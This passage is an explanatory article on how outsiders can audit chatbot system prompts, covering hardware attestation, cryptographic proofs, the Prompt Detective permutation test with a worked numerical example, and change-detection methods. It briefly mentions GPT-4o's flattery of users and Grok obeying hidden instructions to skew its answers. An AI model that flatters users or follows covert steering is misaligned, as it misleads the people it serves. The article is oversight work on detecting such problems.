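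Speed is one obstacle, because trusted execution environments have less computing power for large models than GPUs, the chips that normally run them, according to *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), which proposes dividing the work between the two. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to govern AI models in use and judged hardware attestation near-term, meaning the technology exists but needs roughly two or three more years of integration. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a feature. Ansari also considered companies that subvert attestation or lie about which model they are running, and found none of the 20 methods adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

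Cryptographic proofs let users check which model and prompt produced an answer without relying on a trusted chip. The company commits to a model and a prompt by publishing a value, much like a hash, that fixes each of them. With each answer, it sends a proof that it ran that model on that prompt, which the user can check without seeing the weights. Standard methods turn every calculation in the model into mathematical constraints, which takes minutes per query for large models, according to *TensorCommitments* (2026). That paper proposes also committing to the model's intermediate results, so that a few proofs can replace a full rerun. The company could also save time by proving only a random sample of answers, chosen by someone outside the company.

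### Testing the answers

All of these methods need the company's cooperation, but outsiders can compare answers without it. Levin and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this, called Prompt Detective, to catch companies that had copied someone else's prompt (*Has My System Prompt Been Used?*). Kröger and Barkett (2025) adapted it to detect political and religious steering (*Don't Change My View*).

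In an invented example, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot runs on its published prompt. The auditor gives the published prompt to the same model through the API and asks four times whether a city should ban cars from its center. The auditor then asks the live chatbot the same question four times and scores every answer from 0 (firmly against the ban) to 10 (firmly for it).

| | Scores | Average |
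|---|---|---|
| Model with the published prompt | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 3.75 |
| Live chatbot | 5, 7, 8, 9 | 7.25 |

The averages differ by 3.5 points. But a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some difference would appear even if the prompts were identical. To find out how much, the auditor pools the eight scores and considers all 70 ways of dividing them into two groups of four. If the prompts are the same, each division is equally likely. The averages differ by at least 3.5 points in 4 of the 70, which gives a p-value of

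$$p = \frac{4}{70} \approx 0.057.$$

This is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the auditor cannot conclude that the prompts differ.

If a second question, about rent control, produces the same scores, the auditor shuffles the answers within each question, which allows 70 × 70 = 4,900 combinations. The average difference over both questions reaches 3.5 points in only 16 of them, so the p-value falls to about 0.003.

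Prompt Detective replaces the scores with embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each answer. It averages the embeddings in each group and calculates the cosine similarity $s$ of the two averages, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. It then shuffles the answers $N$ times at random, since there are usually far too many combinations to try them all, and calculates

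$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles with similarity} \le s}{N}.$$

Kröger and Barkett ran 650 comparisons on four models. The test missed 10 of the 454 comparisons in which the prompts differed and gave 5 false alarms in the other 196. For Grok 4, they took the prompt from xAI's repository and wrote a second version that favored a conservative Christian worldview. The test got all 50 Grok comparisons right, which suggests it works on long, realistic prompts, though they tried only one alteration. They could not use the altered prompt from the "white genocide" incident because xAI had never published it.

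### What a statistical alarm means

The hardest part of auditing a real chatbot is finding something to compare it with. Claude's published prompt lacks the tool instructions, so the app would probably fail the auditor's test even if Anthropic had been completely honest about the rest. It is more useful to compare the chatbot's answers with its own earlier ones, by asking the same questions every day and checking whether the company announced a change when the answers shifted. If it didn't, critics can ask the company what changed on that date.

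Daily testing with a cutoff of 0.05 would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) offers a framework that controls the error rate over many comparisons and measures the size of each change. The size matters because, as Kröger and Barkett note, even a typing error in a system prompt can trigger Prompt Detective.

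Frequent tests can at least be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests only one token at a time. Some APIs report the probabilities a model assigned to the most likely first tokens, and the method tests whether their averages have changed between two sets of requests. It cannot monitor an ordinary chat app, which does not reveal these probabilities.

An alarm also does not identify the cause. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several possibilities, including a new system prompt, further training, compression of the model, and infrastructure faults such as requests sent to the wrong servers. Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025 could have set off an alarm, and an auditor who then accused the company of secretly editing Claude's system prompt would have been wrong.

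A test that finds no hidden instruction proves even less, because an instruction may affect only a few subjects. One told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, and questions about car bans would probably not reveal it. Kröger and Barkett did detect hidden conspiracy beliefs with general political questions, but their prompts gave the model an outlook that could affect many answers. A company could also recognize an auditor's account and give it a different prompt from everyone else's.

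### What no prompt check can show about training

Even a verified prompt does not explain behavior that comes from post-training. In April 2025, attestation would have confirmed that ChatGPT's prompt contained the line about matching the user's vibe, which would have strengthened the mistaken belief that the line caused the model's behavior.

Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a behavior comes from the system prompt or from training by questioning the same model through an API with and without the published prompt. If the behavior remains without the prompt, training is the likelier cause, unless the company also adds hidden instructions to the API. Statistical tests with a fixed prompt, or an attested hash of the weights, can help show that a company has changed the model itself.

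None of this reveals why the company trained the model as it did. The weights do not record which answers annotators preferred or how much a thumbs-up click counted. A behavior specification helps because anyone can test the model against it. But a model that flatters people despite its specification may do so because the training failed or because the company also rewarded something else, such as daily use, and the answers could look identical. Telling these causes apart requires training records, internal test results or employee testimony.

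Officials have some ways to ask for such evidence. Federal agencies can request information about post-training under M-26-04, and the AI Office can demand further documentation from signatories, but users have no equivalent right. The records behind GPT-4o's flattery are more likely to come out through the 42 states' subpoena to OpenAI than through any disclosure rule now in force.
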